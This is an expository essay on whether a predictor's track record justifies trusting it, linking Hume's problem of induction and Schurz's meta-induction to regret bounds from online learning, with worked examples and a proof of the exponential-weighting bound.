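# Regret bounds and meta-induction as grounds for trusting a predictor's track record

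## Why would a good track record justify trusting a predictor?

A predictor is anything that makes forecasts, such as a meteorologist, a rule of thumb, a scientific theory or a trained machine-learning model. Its track record consists of its past forecasts and a score for how far off each one was. People often rely on such records, for instance when they choose a weather service or a doctor, and philosophers have long asked whether the records give them a reason to. This question is part of the problem of induction, which is how observed cases can support beliefs about unobserved ones. Since about 1990, researchers in a branch of computer science called online learning, or prediction with expert advice, have proved theorems that bear on the question. The theorems concern a forecaster who combines the forecasts of several predictors, giving more weight to those with better records. They hold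 no matter what happens next. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used them to build a justification of induction. He calls the policy of relying on methods in proportion to their past success meta-induction.

A predictor's past success doesn't guarantee its future success, though people often treat it as a reason to rely on the predictor. Suppose a weather service has forecast rain correctly on 90 of the last 100 days. It is logically possible that it will be wrong on every one of the next 100. The climate may shift, the service may change its methods, or the 90 correct forecasts may have been luck. The inference looks reasonable if we add the premise that predictors that have done well tend to keep doing well, but that premise is also a claim about the future and needs its own support.

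### Hume's circle

The classic argument that no such support exists comes from David Hume's *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*. Hume observes that the bread he ate before nourished him, and asks what entitles him to expect the same of the next loaf. He can see its colour and feel its weight, but he cannot see what makes bread nourishing. His inference from past loaves to the next one seems to rest on an assumption that the future will resemble the past.

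Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle and presents Hume's case against it as a dilemma. An argument for the principle must be either demonstrative, proceeding by reason alone, or probable, drawing on experience. A demonstrative argument cannot establish the principle, because it proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes (Hume imagines trees that flourish in December and decay in June). A probable argument cannot establish it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will be like the past. Anyone who defends the principle by pointing out that it has worked so far is therefore, in Hume's phrase, "evidently going in a circle".

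The same applies to the weather service. "Good records have been a good guide in the past" describes past records, and the user can infer something about tomorrow from it only if he already trusts good records as a guide.

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon thought this circularity fatal. In *The Problem of Induction*, he imagines a crystal gazer who is told that his predictions have a poor record. The gazer consults his crystal ball and predicts that crystal gazing will soon do very well. He asks why he may not use his method to justify itself if scientists may use theirs. Salmon also found a tidier version, which Schurz sets beside the ordinary inductive argument in *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021). It uses counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what one has observed. Its defender argues that counter-inductions have mostly failed in the past and therefore, by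 counter-induction, will mostly succeed from now on. The premise is true and the argument has the same form as the inductivist's, but the two conclusions cannot both be true. A user of forecasts could similarly justify choosing the predictor with the worst record, on the grounds that this choice has gone badly so far and will therefore go well in future.

Some philosophers think that the circle is harmless. Max Black pointed out that the inductive defence of induction uses the rule it defends but does not assume its conclusion as a premise. Philosophers call this rule-circularity, and Henderson notes that deduction is in the same position, since nobody can argue for the basic rules of logic without using them. She also reports David Papineau's reply to the counter-inductivist, which is that the argument is meant only to check that our beliefs are coherent, not to convert a sceptic. This is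 a fair defence of an argument with so modest an aim, but it does little to help someone who must decide which of two predictors to believe, since the counter-inductivist's beliefs are just as coherent.

Others, known as externalists, hold that a method is justified if it is in fact reliable, whether or not its user can tell. Schurz replies that a user has access only to a method's past record, and that the inference from this record to reliability is what is in dispute. Counter-induction also does not always lose. He considers the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and a simple inductive rule that predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 1 on the first round and in a tie. The rule predicts 1, but the first digit is 0. It then predicts 0, but the next digit is 1. The digits are now tied, so it predicts 1 again, and the next digit is 0. This pattern repeats, so a counter-inductive rule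 that always predicts the opposite digit is right in every round.

### Reichenbach's wager

Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but denied that it settles whether induction can be justified. Hume had assumed that justifying induction requires showing that its conclusions are true, or at least likely. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach offers a different standard, which he illustrates with a gravely ill patient. The physician does not know whether an operation will save the patient, but knows that "if there is any remedy, it is an operation", and that is reason enough to operate. Reichenbach wanted to show, similarly, that if any method of prediction works, induction does. One could then defend induction as the best available choice without claiming that it will succeed.

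To prove this, he defined the aim of induction as finding the limit of a frequency, which is the value that the proportion of some event approaches as observations accumulate. His inductive method, known in the literature as the straight rule, estimates that limit as the proportion observed so far. If there is a limit, the straight rule will find it. This is almost true by definition, because a limit of p means that the observed proportion eventually stays as close to p as one likes, and the rule's estimate is the observed proportion. If there is no limit, every method fails because there is nothing to find. The straight rule therefore succeeds if any method does.

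Critics found weaknesses in this argument early on. Many other rules pass the same test. A rule that ignores the data and guesses one half for the first million observations, then switches to the observed proportion, also converges, so Reichenbach's proof doesn't constrain what we should believe now. The analogy with the operation also assumes that we lose little by trying. Henderson cites Marc Lange's comment on a related example of Reichenbach's, in which a fisherman casts his net in unexplored water. Lange notes that the advice to cast is good only if the fisherman loses nothing by doing so. Someone who relies on a bad predictor usually does lose something.

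But the objection that defeated the argument concerns its second case, the claim that every method fails when there is no limiting frequency. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, traces the objection to Herz in 1936 and calls it the most destructive of all. The claim is false, as a sequence from Schurz shows: one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, sixteen 1s, and so on, with each block twice as long as the one before. At the ends of these blocks the proportion of 1s is 1, 1/3, 5/7, 1/3 and 21/31, and it keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third. Yet anyone who has noticed the doubling can predict every digit. The rule that bets on the more common digit so far gets the first five of the sixteen 1s wrong, and then the first twelve of the thirty-two 0s that follow. A clairvoyant could predict even a sequence with no pattern at all. This counts against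 Reichenbach whether or not clairvoyants exist, because his claim was supposed to hold in every possible world, and a world with a successful clairvoyant is possible.

Salmon wrote much later, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most other philosophers.

### From events to methods

Reichenbach had an answer to the clairvoyant objection, and the later work grows out of it. He said we could recognise a real clairvoyant only by checking how often her predictions come true and projecting that frequency forward, which is induction again. But this means applying the straight rule to methods as well as to events. Applied to the digits of the doubling sequence, the rule yields an estimate somewhere between one third and two thirds. Applied to the successes of someone who has spotted the doubling, it leads us to expect that her next forecast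 will be correct. These results give us different guidance, and Reichenbach never worked out how one rule could support both. Henderson points out that his reply shows only that induction about methods could detect a method that beats induction about events, not that no such method exists.

She draws on a distinction between object-induction and meta-induction that goes back to Brian Skyrms. Object-induction projects regularities among events. For example, it has rained on most April days, so it will probably rain on this one. Meta-induction projects the success of methods. If one service has forecast April rain better than the others, for instance, its forecast deserves more weight. Schurz claims the guarantee only for meta-induction. The clairvoyant is then no longer a counterexample, because if her forecasts are available and her record is good, the meta-inductivist follows her and does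 nearly as well.

This policy could be optimal, which is a weaker property than being reliable. A reliable method is guaranteed to succeed, and Hume's argument rules out proving that of any method, since prediction may be hopeless in our world. An optimal method is guaranteed only to do about as well as any available alternative, so it does badly if they all do. One can therefore hope to prove optimality by mathematics alone, without assuming that the future resembles the past, and the theorems of online learning do prove it for certain ways of weighting predictors. Schurz also argues that scientific induction inherits some of this support because of its good record, but that step can be challenged separately.

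### The prediction game

The theorems define "about as well" exactly, using a repeated prediction game. A forecaster can see the forecasts and track records of a pool of K predictors. In each round, the predictors announce their forecasts, then the forecaster announces her own, the outcome appears, and everyone receives a score. The game doesn't restrict how outcomes are generated, so they may follow a law, depend on coin flips, or have no pattern at all.

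The score is a loss, a number that measures how bad a forecast was given the outcome, here always between 0 and 1. Suppose rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and a predictor gives rain a probability of 0.8. The absolute loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, so it is 0.2 if it rains and 0.8 if it does not. The square loss is that distance squared, so it is 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. The choice of loss can change which predictor has the better record. Suppose it rains two days in a row. A predictor who forecast 0.5 both times has a total absolute loss of 1.0 and a total square loss of 0.5. One who forecast 1 and then 0.1 has totals of 0.9 and 0.81. The second predictor does better on absolute loss and the first on square loss, so judging a track record always requires a decision about which errors matter.

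Regret compares the forecaster with the pool. Let L(F) be her total loss after n rounds and L(k) the total loss of predictor k. Then

regret = L(F) − the smallest of L(1), …, L(K)

and the regret rate is regret divided by n. Sterkenburg defines regret against each predictor separately; the regret defined here is the largest of those differences, because the predictor with the smallest loss is the hardest to match. Take a pool of two, A and B, and ten rounds:

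| | Total loss | Loss per round | Forecaster's loss minus this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 3.1 | 0.31 | – |
| Predictor A | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| Predictor B | 4.0 | 0.40 | −0.9 |

A turned out best, so the forecaster's regret is 3.1 − 2.4 = 0.7 and her regret rate is 0.07. She did 0.07 worse per round than if she had copied A from the start, though she could not have known to do that. A forecaster is optimal in the long run if, whatever the sequence of outcomes, her regret rate falls to zero or below as the rounds go on.

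Regret doesn't measure how good the forecasts were. If the totals were 9.1 for the forecaster, 8.4 for A and 10.0 for B, her regret would still be 0.7, even though all three would have been nearly as wrong as possible over ten rounds.

### Predictors that nobody can look inside

Nothing in the game depends on how a predictor arrives at its forecasts, which makes the framework attractive for learned models. Their behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical parameters that users usually cannot examine and could not interpret if they did, so the track record may be the main thing users can inspect. A trained model is a clear example of what Hume called "intricate machinery or secret structure of parts". He remarked that where an effect depends on such a thing, everyone agrees that we learn about it from experience alone.

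Inspecting a model's parameters would help in some ways, for instance by revealing that it relies on a cue that is about to disappear, but it would not solve Hume's problem of induction. Someone with the full set of parameters could calculate what the model will forecast for a given input. Whether that forecast will match the outcome also depends on the world, which they can only judge from experience. In this respect, the user of an opaque model is not much worse off than the user of a transparent one.

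A forecaster needs something to compare a model with. If the pool contains only one model, a forecaster who copies it has zero regret in every round, however bad the model is.

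## How can a forecaster keep up with the best predictor on every possible sequence?

On some sequences, a forecaster who always copies the predictor with the smallest total loss so far is wrong every time. Computer scientists call this policy follow the leader, and Schurz calls it imitate-the-best.

### Why copying the leader fails

A forecaster must predict 0 or 1 in each round, with a loss of 1 for each mistake, and can copy either of two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1". She copies the leader, or "always 1" if they are tied. This means she predicts the more common digit so far, the rule that was wrong in every round of Schurz's alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. After 1,000 rounds of that sequence, she has made 1,000 mistakes and each constant predictor has made 500. Her regret is therefore 500, and her regret rate stays at about one half however long the game lasts.

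The policy fails here because the lead keeps changing and she responds one round too late. Sterkenburg notes that follow the leader works well when the lead seldom changes. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, adds that its regret stays below a constant if the predictors' losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The policy can also work when the lead changes often, if successive leaders make similar forecasts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in the standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, consider square loss and a pool of constant predictors, in the simplest case one for every number between 0 and 1. The leader is the predictor whose number equals the average of the past outcomes. The outcome in round t moves that average by at most 1/t, so successive leaders are close together. They show that the regret after n rounds is at most 8(1 + ln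 n), or about 63 after 1,000 rounds. But a guarantee for every sequence cannot depend on these conditions.

A more cautious rule doesn't help if it is deterministic and its forecasts must be 0 or 1. Anyone who knows the rule can work out its first forecast, choose the opposite digit as the first outcome, and do the same in each later round, given the outcomes so far. The rule is then wrong in all n rounds. Exactly one of the two constant predictors is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to n and one of them makes at most n/2. The forecaster's regret is therefore at least n/2. The argument doesn't require a real opponent, because a guarantee for all sequences has to cover this one too.

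A deterministic rule can still achieve something weaker. Suppose first that one predictor in the pool never errs, though the forecaster doesn't know which. She can take a majority vote among the predictors that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the voters were wrong and lose their vote. With 1,000 predictors she therefore makes at most nine mistakes. If no predictor is perfect, striking out everyone who errs would soon empty the pool. Littlestone and Warmuth proposed a weighted vote for this case in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1991). In the version that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse, the forecaster sides with the answer that has more total weight behind it, and then multiplies the weight of each predictor that was wrong by a fixed factor, such as one half. With that factor her mistakes number at most

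2.41 × (mistakes of the best predictor + log₂ K).

If the best of ten predictors makes 20 mistakes, the forecaster makes at most 56. A factor closer to 1 brings the multiplier down towards 2 but increases the part of the bound that depends on K. The multiplier cannot go below 2, because for any deterministic rule there is a sequence on which it makes at least twice as many mistakes as the better of the two constant predictors. Ortner writes that a suitable choice of the factor gives the weighted vote a regret of order √(n ln K). This cannot be right for a deterministic vote, which can make n mistakes while the better constant predictor makes at most n/2, a regret of at least n/2.

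### Exponential weighting

The forecaster can do much better if she may forecast any number between 0 and 1. Under absolute loss, a forecast of 0.5 gives her a loss of 0.5 whichever outcome appears, so nobody can increase her loss by choosing the outcome after seeing the forecast. But if she always forecast 0.5 and every outcome were 1, she would lose 500 over 1,000 rounds, while the predictor "always 1" would lose nothing. She therefore has to move towards predictors with better records, but slowly enough to limit the extra loss if the outcomes reverse each time she moves.

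Exponential weighting does this in three steps:

1. Before the first round, give every predictor a weight of 1.
2. In each round, forecast the weighted average of the predictors' forecasts.
3. When the outcome appears, multiply each predictor's weight by e^(−η × its loss in that round).

After any number of rounds, a predictor's weight is e^(−η × its total loss). The learning rate η is positive and sets how fast the weights respond to losses. If η is very large, almost all the weight goes to the current leader, and the method becomes follow the leader. If η is tiny, the forecaster keeps taking a plain average for a long time.

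The following example has three predictors of rain, A, B and C. It uses absolute loss and η = ln 2 (about 0.69), so each unit of loss halves a predictor's weight. A predictor's share is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights.

| Round | Shares of A, B, C | Forecasts of A, B, C | Forecaster | Outcome | Her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.533 | 1 | 0.467 |
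| 2 | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.575 | 1 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.49, 0.30, 0.21 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.513 | 0 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.42, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.641 | 1 | 0.359 |

In round 1 the losses are 0.1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C, so the weights become 0.933, 0.707 and 0.574. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.214, gives the shares for round 2. A's share grows until round 3, when A forecasts rain and the day stays dry. Its share then falls from 0.49 to 0.42. After four rounds the forecaster's total loss is 1.764 and that of A, the best predictor, is 1.1, so her regret is 0.66.

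On the alternating sequence on which follow the leader did badly, the exponentially weighted forecast barely moves. With the theoretically recommended learning rate for two predictors and 1,000 rounds, about 0.074, the forecast alternates between 0.5 and 0.48. The forecaster's total loss is about 509, compared with 500 for each constant predictor.

*Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2014) credits the method to Littlestone and Warmuth and, independently, to Vovk, whose version is known as the aggregating algorithm. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi trace the older aim of doing nearly as well as the best option in hindsight to work on repeated games by Hannan and Blackwell in the 1950s.

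### Proof of the regret bound

The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes and every set of forecasts, provided the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is convex (explained below). The proof given here, from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, tracks the sum of all the weights. This sum must shrink when the forecaster does badly, but it can never fall below the weight of the best predictor, so there is a limit to how much worse she can do than that predictor.

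Let W(t) be the sum of the weights after t rounds, so W(0) = K. L(F) is again the forecaster's total loss, and L* is the smallest total loss of any predictor in the pool.

*A lower limit on the final sum.* The best predictor's weight at the end is e^(−ηL*), and the other weights are positive, so W(n) is at least e^(−ηL*). Dividing by W(0) = K and taking logarithms gives

ln(W(n)/W(0)) ≥ −ηL* − ln K.

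*The change in one round.* The ratio W(t)/W(t−1) is the average of e^(−η × loss) over the pool, with each predictor counted according to its share. If every predictor had the same loss x in that round, the logarithm of the ratio would be exactly −ηx. Usually the losses differ, and the spread makes the logarithm somewhat larger. A result called Hoeffding's lemma limits how much larger. For any quantity X that lies between 0 and 1 and has average m, the lemma states that

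ln(average of e^(−ηX)) ≤ −ηm + η²/8.

The spread contributes roughly half the variance of X times η², and the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which is where the 8 comes from. Applied to the losses in round t, the lemma gives

ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η × (average loss in the pool) + η²/8.

*From the pool to the forecaster.* A loss is convex if the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the individual losses. Suppose two predictors with equal shares forecast 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1. Their average loss is 0.5 under either absolute or square loss. The forecaster announces 0.5, which costs her 0.5 under absolute loss and only 0.25 under square loss. Both losses are convex, so her loss in a round is at most the pool's average loss, and

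ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η × (forecaster's loss) + η²/8.

*All the rounds together.* Adding these inequalities over n rounds gives

ln(W(n)/W(0)) ≤ −ηL(F) + η²n/8.

The left-hand side is also at least −ηL* − ln K. Putting the two together and dividing by η yields the regret bound:

L(F) − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηn/8.

The example with A, B and C is consistent with the proof. Over the four rounds, the sum of the weights falls from 3 to 0.934. The logarithm of the ratio of the final sum to the initial sum is −1.17, which is between the proof's bounds of −1.86 and −0.98. The actual regret is 0.66, well below the bound of 1.93.

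The proof doesn't use any probabilities of outcomes. Hoeffding's lemma is usually stated for random quantities, but here the averages are weighted by shares that the forecaster chose. The bound therefore holds however the outcomes are generated, even if some predictors know more than the forecaster does. If one of them were a clairvoyant with no losses, L* would be zero and the forecaster's total loss could not exceed the right-hand side.

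Freund and Schapire showed that the idea works without forecasts. In their Hedge algorithm, as Ortner describes it, the learner divides her weight among several options, and her loss is defined as the weighted average of their losses. The step that uses convexity is therefore unnecessary.

### Choosing the learning rate

The two terms of the bound pull in opposite directions. A low learning rate makes (ln K)/η large, because the forecaster takes a long time to shift her weight to a good predictor. A high one makes ηn/8 large, because she overreacts to single rounds. The sum is smallest when the terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln K / n), and the bound is then

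regret ≤ √(n ln K / 2).

For ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, the regret bound is about 34, so if the best predictor loses 200 in total, the forecaster loses at most 234. For 10,000 rounds the bound rises to about 107, but the maximum regret rate falls from 0.034 to 0.011. This maximum is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. The recommended learning rate for 1,000 rounds is 0.136, at which a full unit of loss reduces a predictor's weight by only about 13 per cent.

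The forecaster has to know n in advance to set η in this way, and she doesn't know it if she expects to go on using forecasts indefinitely. One solution, the doubling trick, is to divide time into periods of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds and start afresh in each with the learning rate suited to its length. This multiplies the bound by about 3.41, and the forecaster throws away what she has learned about the predictors each time a new period starts.

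A better solution is to let the learning rate fall as the game goes on, using √(8 ln K / t) in round t. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that the regret after any n rounds is then at most

2√(n ln K / 2) + √(ln K / 8).

The main term is twice as large as before. Schurz uses a slightly looser and simpler form of this result. The first term, divided by n, is 1.414√(ln K / n), and the second is at most 0.354√(ln K / n), so

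regret rate ≤ 1.77√(ln K / n).

This is the guarantee on which he rests the optimality of meta-induction. For ten predictors the two versions compare as follows:

| Rounds | Maximum regret rate, n known | Maximum regret rate, n unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.107 | 0.269 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.027 |

After 100 rounds, the version for unknown n guarantees only that the forecaster has lost at most 0.27 more per round than the best predictor. This is a weak guarantee, since the worst possible loss is 1 per round and always forecasting 0.5 loses 0.5. It becomes useful only after thousands of rounds.

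These worst-case figures improve if some predictor is very good. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that if the forecaster knows L* in advance, she can choose a different η that keeps her regret to at most √(2L* ln K) + ln K. If the best of ten predictors loses only 20 over 1,000 rounds, this is about 12, compared with 34 from the general bound. She cannot normally know L* beforehand, but she can adjust η to the best predictor's loss so far, which roughly doubles the first term.

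### Bayesian updating as a special case

Forecasters who state probabilities often use logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 0.8 for rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. This loss has no upper limit, so the proof above doesn't apply to it, but a simpler one gives a stronger result.

When η = 1, a predictor's weight is e^(−its total loss), which equals the product of the probabilities it gave to the outcomes that occurred. This product is called the predictor's likelihood. Dividing it by the sum of all K likelihoods gives the predictor's probability under Bayes's rule, if all K predictors start out equally probable. Suppose one predictor gives rain a probability of 0.8 each day and another gives it 0.5. After two rainy days their likelihoods are 0.64 and 0.25, and their shares are 0.72 and 0.28. The weighted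 forecast for the third day is 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.5 ≈ 0.72, which is also the Bayesian probability of rain.

The regret bound takes two lines. The probability that the Bayesian forecaster gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the K likelihoods. An average of K positive numbers is at least 1/K times the largest of them, so taking −ln of both sides gives

L(F) ≤ L* + ln K.

With ten predictors, the regret never exceeds 2.3, even after a million rounds. The bound holds even if every predictor in the pool is badly wrong about how the outcomes arise, so it doesn't depend on the usual Bayesian interpretation of the shares as probabilities that each predictor is the true one.

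Sterkenburg presents the other weighting methods as generalisations of this Bayesian case. An exercise in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi implies that the connection can be made exact for yes-or-no forecasts. Exponential weights then match the beliefs of a Bayesian who thinks that one predictor is right except for random errors, which occur with probability 1/(1 + e^η). At the learning rate recommended for ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, this probability is 0.47, so a forecaster who wants to be safe on every sequence must treat each record almost as if it came from coin tosses.

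### Which other losses allow a constant bound

The general bound grows with n because Hoeffding's lemma adds η²/8 in every round. For some losses this addition is unnecessary. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call a loss exp-concave if, for some η, the quantity e^(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. Concavity means that its value at an average forecast is at least the average of its values at the individual forecasts. The average over the pool is W(t)/W(t−1), so for such a loss

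W(t)/W(t−1) ≤ e^(−η × forecaster's loss).

The same argument without the η²/8 term gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η for every n. Square loss is exp-concave for η up to 1/2, so the regret is at most 2 ln K, or about 4.6 for ten predictors. Logarithmic loss is exp-concave for η = 1, which gives the Bayesian bound again.

Absolute loss is not exp-concave for any η. Under square loss, averaging the forecasts of predictors that disagree gives the forecaster a lower loss than the pool's average. If two predictors forecast 0 and 1 and she weights them equally, her square loss is 0.25 below their average, but her absolute loss equals their average. This reduction under square loss can even let her beat the best predictor. On the alternating sequence, with square loss and η = 1/2, she loses about 319 in 1,000 rounds, while "always 0" and "always 1" lose 500 each. Under absolute loss, exponential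 weighting with a fixed learning rate never beats the best predictor.

Vovk's aggregating algorithm extends the constant bound to a wider class called mixable losses. In each round it looks for a forecast, not necessarily the weighted average, that satisfies the inequality above whatever the outcome. A loss is mixable if such a forecast always exists for some η. The algorithm guarantees a regret of at most c ln K, with the smallest possible c for each mixable loss. Under square loss, a forecaster can therefore stay within a few points of the best predictor forever, whereas under absolute loss the gap it can guarantee grows with √n.

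### Limits on any forecaster

No method can remove that gap. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) proved in *How to Use Expert Advice* that, for absolute loss, the smallest regret any forecaster can guarantee approaches √(n ln K / 2) as n and K grow. This matches the upper bound, including the constant.

Their argument uses coin tosses. Suppose the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, and each predictor forecasts by tossing its own coin. Every forecaster then has an expected loss of n/2, because she can't do better than chance against a fair coin. Each of the K predictors also has an expected loss of n/2, but the luckiest will probably do better. When n and K are large, its loss is lower by about √(n ln K / 2) on average, and this difference is the forecaster's expected regret. Some particular sequence must produce at least the expected regret, so she cannot guarantee less. With ten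 predictors and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest predictor's loss is about 24 below 500 on average, so no method could guarantee a regret below about 24. Exponential weighting guarantees a regret of at most 34.

In this construction the best predictor has no skill. The forecaster falls behind it because nobody could have known which predictor would be lucky. Positive regret therefore does not always mean that she used the track records badly.

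For small pools of predictors, other methods do somewhat better than exponential weighting. In 1965 Cover found the lowest regret that can be guaranteed with two predictors, which is approximately √(n/2π) over n rounds, or about 12.6 for 1,000 rounds. Exponential weighting guarantees at most 18.6. Gravin and colleagues describe the optimal method for two predictors, which follows each one with the probability that it would finish in the lead if coin tosses decided every remaining round. They prove that no form of exponential weighting is equivalent to it. The improvement is only a constant factor, so regret still grows with √n.

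Sterkenburg reports that for any loss function, one can construct a pool of predictors and a sequence on which every forecaster's regret is at least of order ln K. No constant bound can therefore be of lower order than the Bayesian one.

### When the answer must be yes or no

Some decisions require a yes or no, so a forecast of 0.48 won't do. A doctor must decide whether to operate, and a scientist may have to say which of two results an experiment will give. In such cases the forecaster can choose her answer at random, using the weighted average as the probability of "yes". If the average is 0.48, she answers "yes" with probability 0.48. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that the absolute loss of a forecast is exactly the probability of a mistake when she answers this way. The regret bound √(n ln K / 2) therefore applies to her expected number of mistakes.

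Her actual number of mistakes may differ from this. On a fixed sequence of 1,000 rounds its standard deviation is at most about 16, so bad luck can add roughly as many mistakes as the theorem typically allows for regret. The method also assumes that the outcome of each round is independent of her toss in that round, though it may depend on the probability she uses and on her earlier tosses. Someone who could see the coin land before choosing the outcome could make her wrong every time, as can happen to a deterministic forecaster.

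In weather forecasting this assumption is harmless, since the forecaster's coin toss doesn't affect whether it rains. Schurz objects that it is still an assumption about the world, and that a justification of induction should not need one. He proposes a collective of forecasters who share the same weights and split their answers in proportion to the weighted average. If the average is 0.48 and there are 100 forecasters, 48 answer "yes" and 52 answer "no". Whichever outcome occurs, their average loss equals the absolute loss of predicting 0.48, so even an opponent who sees all the answers first can't raise it above that. The only additional error comes from rounding the weighted average to a whole number of forecasters. With 100 forecasters, this is at most 0.005 per round, or 5 over 1,000 rounds.

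Sterkenburg accepts Schurz's point about independence but thinks the collective imperfectly imitates a single forecaster who states probabilities. He would rather allow probabilistic forecasts from the start, which is the simpler solution if the aim is well-supported degrees of belief. The collective is more useful to an institution that makes many similar decisions at once and cares about their average result. Neither solution protects a single person who must answer yes or no when the outcome may depend on her answer. Her strongest general guarantee comes from the weighted vote, which limits her to about twice as many mistakes as the best predictor makes.

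## Does the guarantee solve the problem of induction?

The regret bound supports relying on whichever predictors have good records. It can't show which predictors those are, so it doesn't by itself favour science over astrology. Schurz therefore combines it with a claim about the predictors' actual records.

### The argument in two steps

Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, sets the argument out like this:

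1. Meta-induction is optimal among all accessible methods. This is a theorem and assumes nothing about the world.
2. Object-induction has so far predicted better than every accessible non-inductive method. This is an observation about the past.

He concludes that we are justified in continuing to favour object-induction. A method is accessible to a forecaster if she can run it herself or can see its forecasts, even if she doesn't know how it works.

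The argument resembles the circular one that Hume rejected, but here meta-induction supports the step from "induction has worked" to "rely on induction", and the proof that justifies meta-induction doesn't depend on how well induction has done. Sterkenburg describes the older difficulty as a regress in which induction about events needs support from induction about methods, which seems to need support from a still higher kind of induction, and so on. The proof stops this regress at the level of methods. A rival policy for choosing among methods doesn't restart it, because the forecaster can add that policy to her pool as another predictor.

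The empirical step requires some idea of what object-induction is. Schurz gives the simple example of a family of rules from Rudolf Carnap. If an event has occurred k times in n rounds, the rule gives it a probability of (k + λ/2)/(n + λ) in the next round, where λ sets how cautiously the rule learns. After seven rainy days out of ten, λ = 0 gives 0.7, which is Reichenbach's straight rule, and λ = 2 gives 0.67, which is Laplace's rule of succession. There are countless other inductive methods, and Schurz thinks he doesn't need a sharp definition that covers them all. Sterkenburg agrees and proposes treating the scientific method as a single predictor that competes with horoscopes and the forecasts of demagogues. Hume's argument doesn't depend on a definition either, because it applies to any inductive method.

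The philosopher Brian Pitts has questioned whether the two steps fit together. The theorem does not rule out clairvoyants, yet people usually dismiss them because they conflict with what science has found by object-induction. Schurz replies that he dismisses them only because their forecasts have a poor record.

### Optimality and dominance

More than one method can be optimal, which weakened Reichenbach's defence of the straight rule. Schurz therefore adds a claim of dominance. One method dominates another if, when the other is in its pool, it never does worse in the long run and sometimes does better.

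Meta-induction dominates every method that ignores the other predictors, including every form of object-induction. For any such method R, there is a sequence in which each outcome is 1 if R forecasts less than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. R has an absolute loss of at least 0.5 in every round of this sequence, but another predictor who knows how R behaves can forecast every outcome correctly. If a meta-inductivist has both in her pool, her loss rate falls to zero. On any other sequence, she does no worse than R in the long run, because her method is optimal.

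She also dominates forecasters who use track records badly, such as those who follow the leader or weight predictors in direct proportion to their success rates. Proportional weighting isn't optimal. Suppose every outcome is 1, A always forecasts 1 and B always forecasts 0.5. Their success rates (one minus the loss rate) are 1 and 0.5, so A gets two thirds of the weight and B one third. The combined forecast is always 0.83, so the forecaster's loss is 0.17 higher than A's in every round. Exponential weighting would reduce B's share towards zero.

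However, dominance doesn't single out one version of meta-induction. In an earlier version, which Sterkenburg describes, Schurz weighted each predictor in proportion to its lead over the forecaster and gave no weight to predictors that were behind her. The regret rate of this method is at most √(K/n), so it is also optimal in the long run, and only its short-run bound distinguishes it from exponential weighting. With 100 predictors and 1,000 rounds, that bound is 0.32, compared with 0.12 for exponential weighting.

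Even though her method is dominant, the meta-inductivist will usually be slightly behind science at any given date if science is the best predictor in her pool, because she needed time to find out that it was the best.

### Long-run success and the next forecast

Sterkenburg argues that long-run optimality can't justify any particular forecast, for the same reason that Reichenbach's proof couldn't. Changing an optimal method's first million forecasts doesn't change its long-run loss rate, so the altered method is optimal too. If long-run optimality were enough to justify a method's forecasts, every possible forecast for tomorrow would be justified.

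The short-run bound rules out most of these altered methods. With ten predictors, Schurz's bound limits the regret rate after 1,000 rounds to 0.085. A forecaster who predicted 0 in all of those rounds, regardless of the records, would have a regret rate of 1 if every outcome were 1 and some predictor had predicted 1 each time.

But even this bound leaves some freedom. A regret rate of 0.085 over 1,000 rounds is a total regret of 85, whereas the more exact form of the result limits the regret of exponential weighting to 68. A forecaster could use exponential weighting in most rounds, predict whatever she liked in the other 16, which might include tomorrow's, and still satisfy Schurz's bound. Sterkenburg suggests defining the best method as the one whose largest possible regret is smallest, and regarding the forecasts of other methods as justified to the extent that they come close to that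 method's forecasts. He adds that the choice between optimal methods stops mattering if one predictor is so far ahead that they all give nearly the same forecast.

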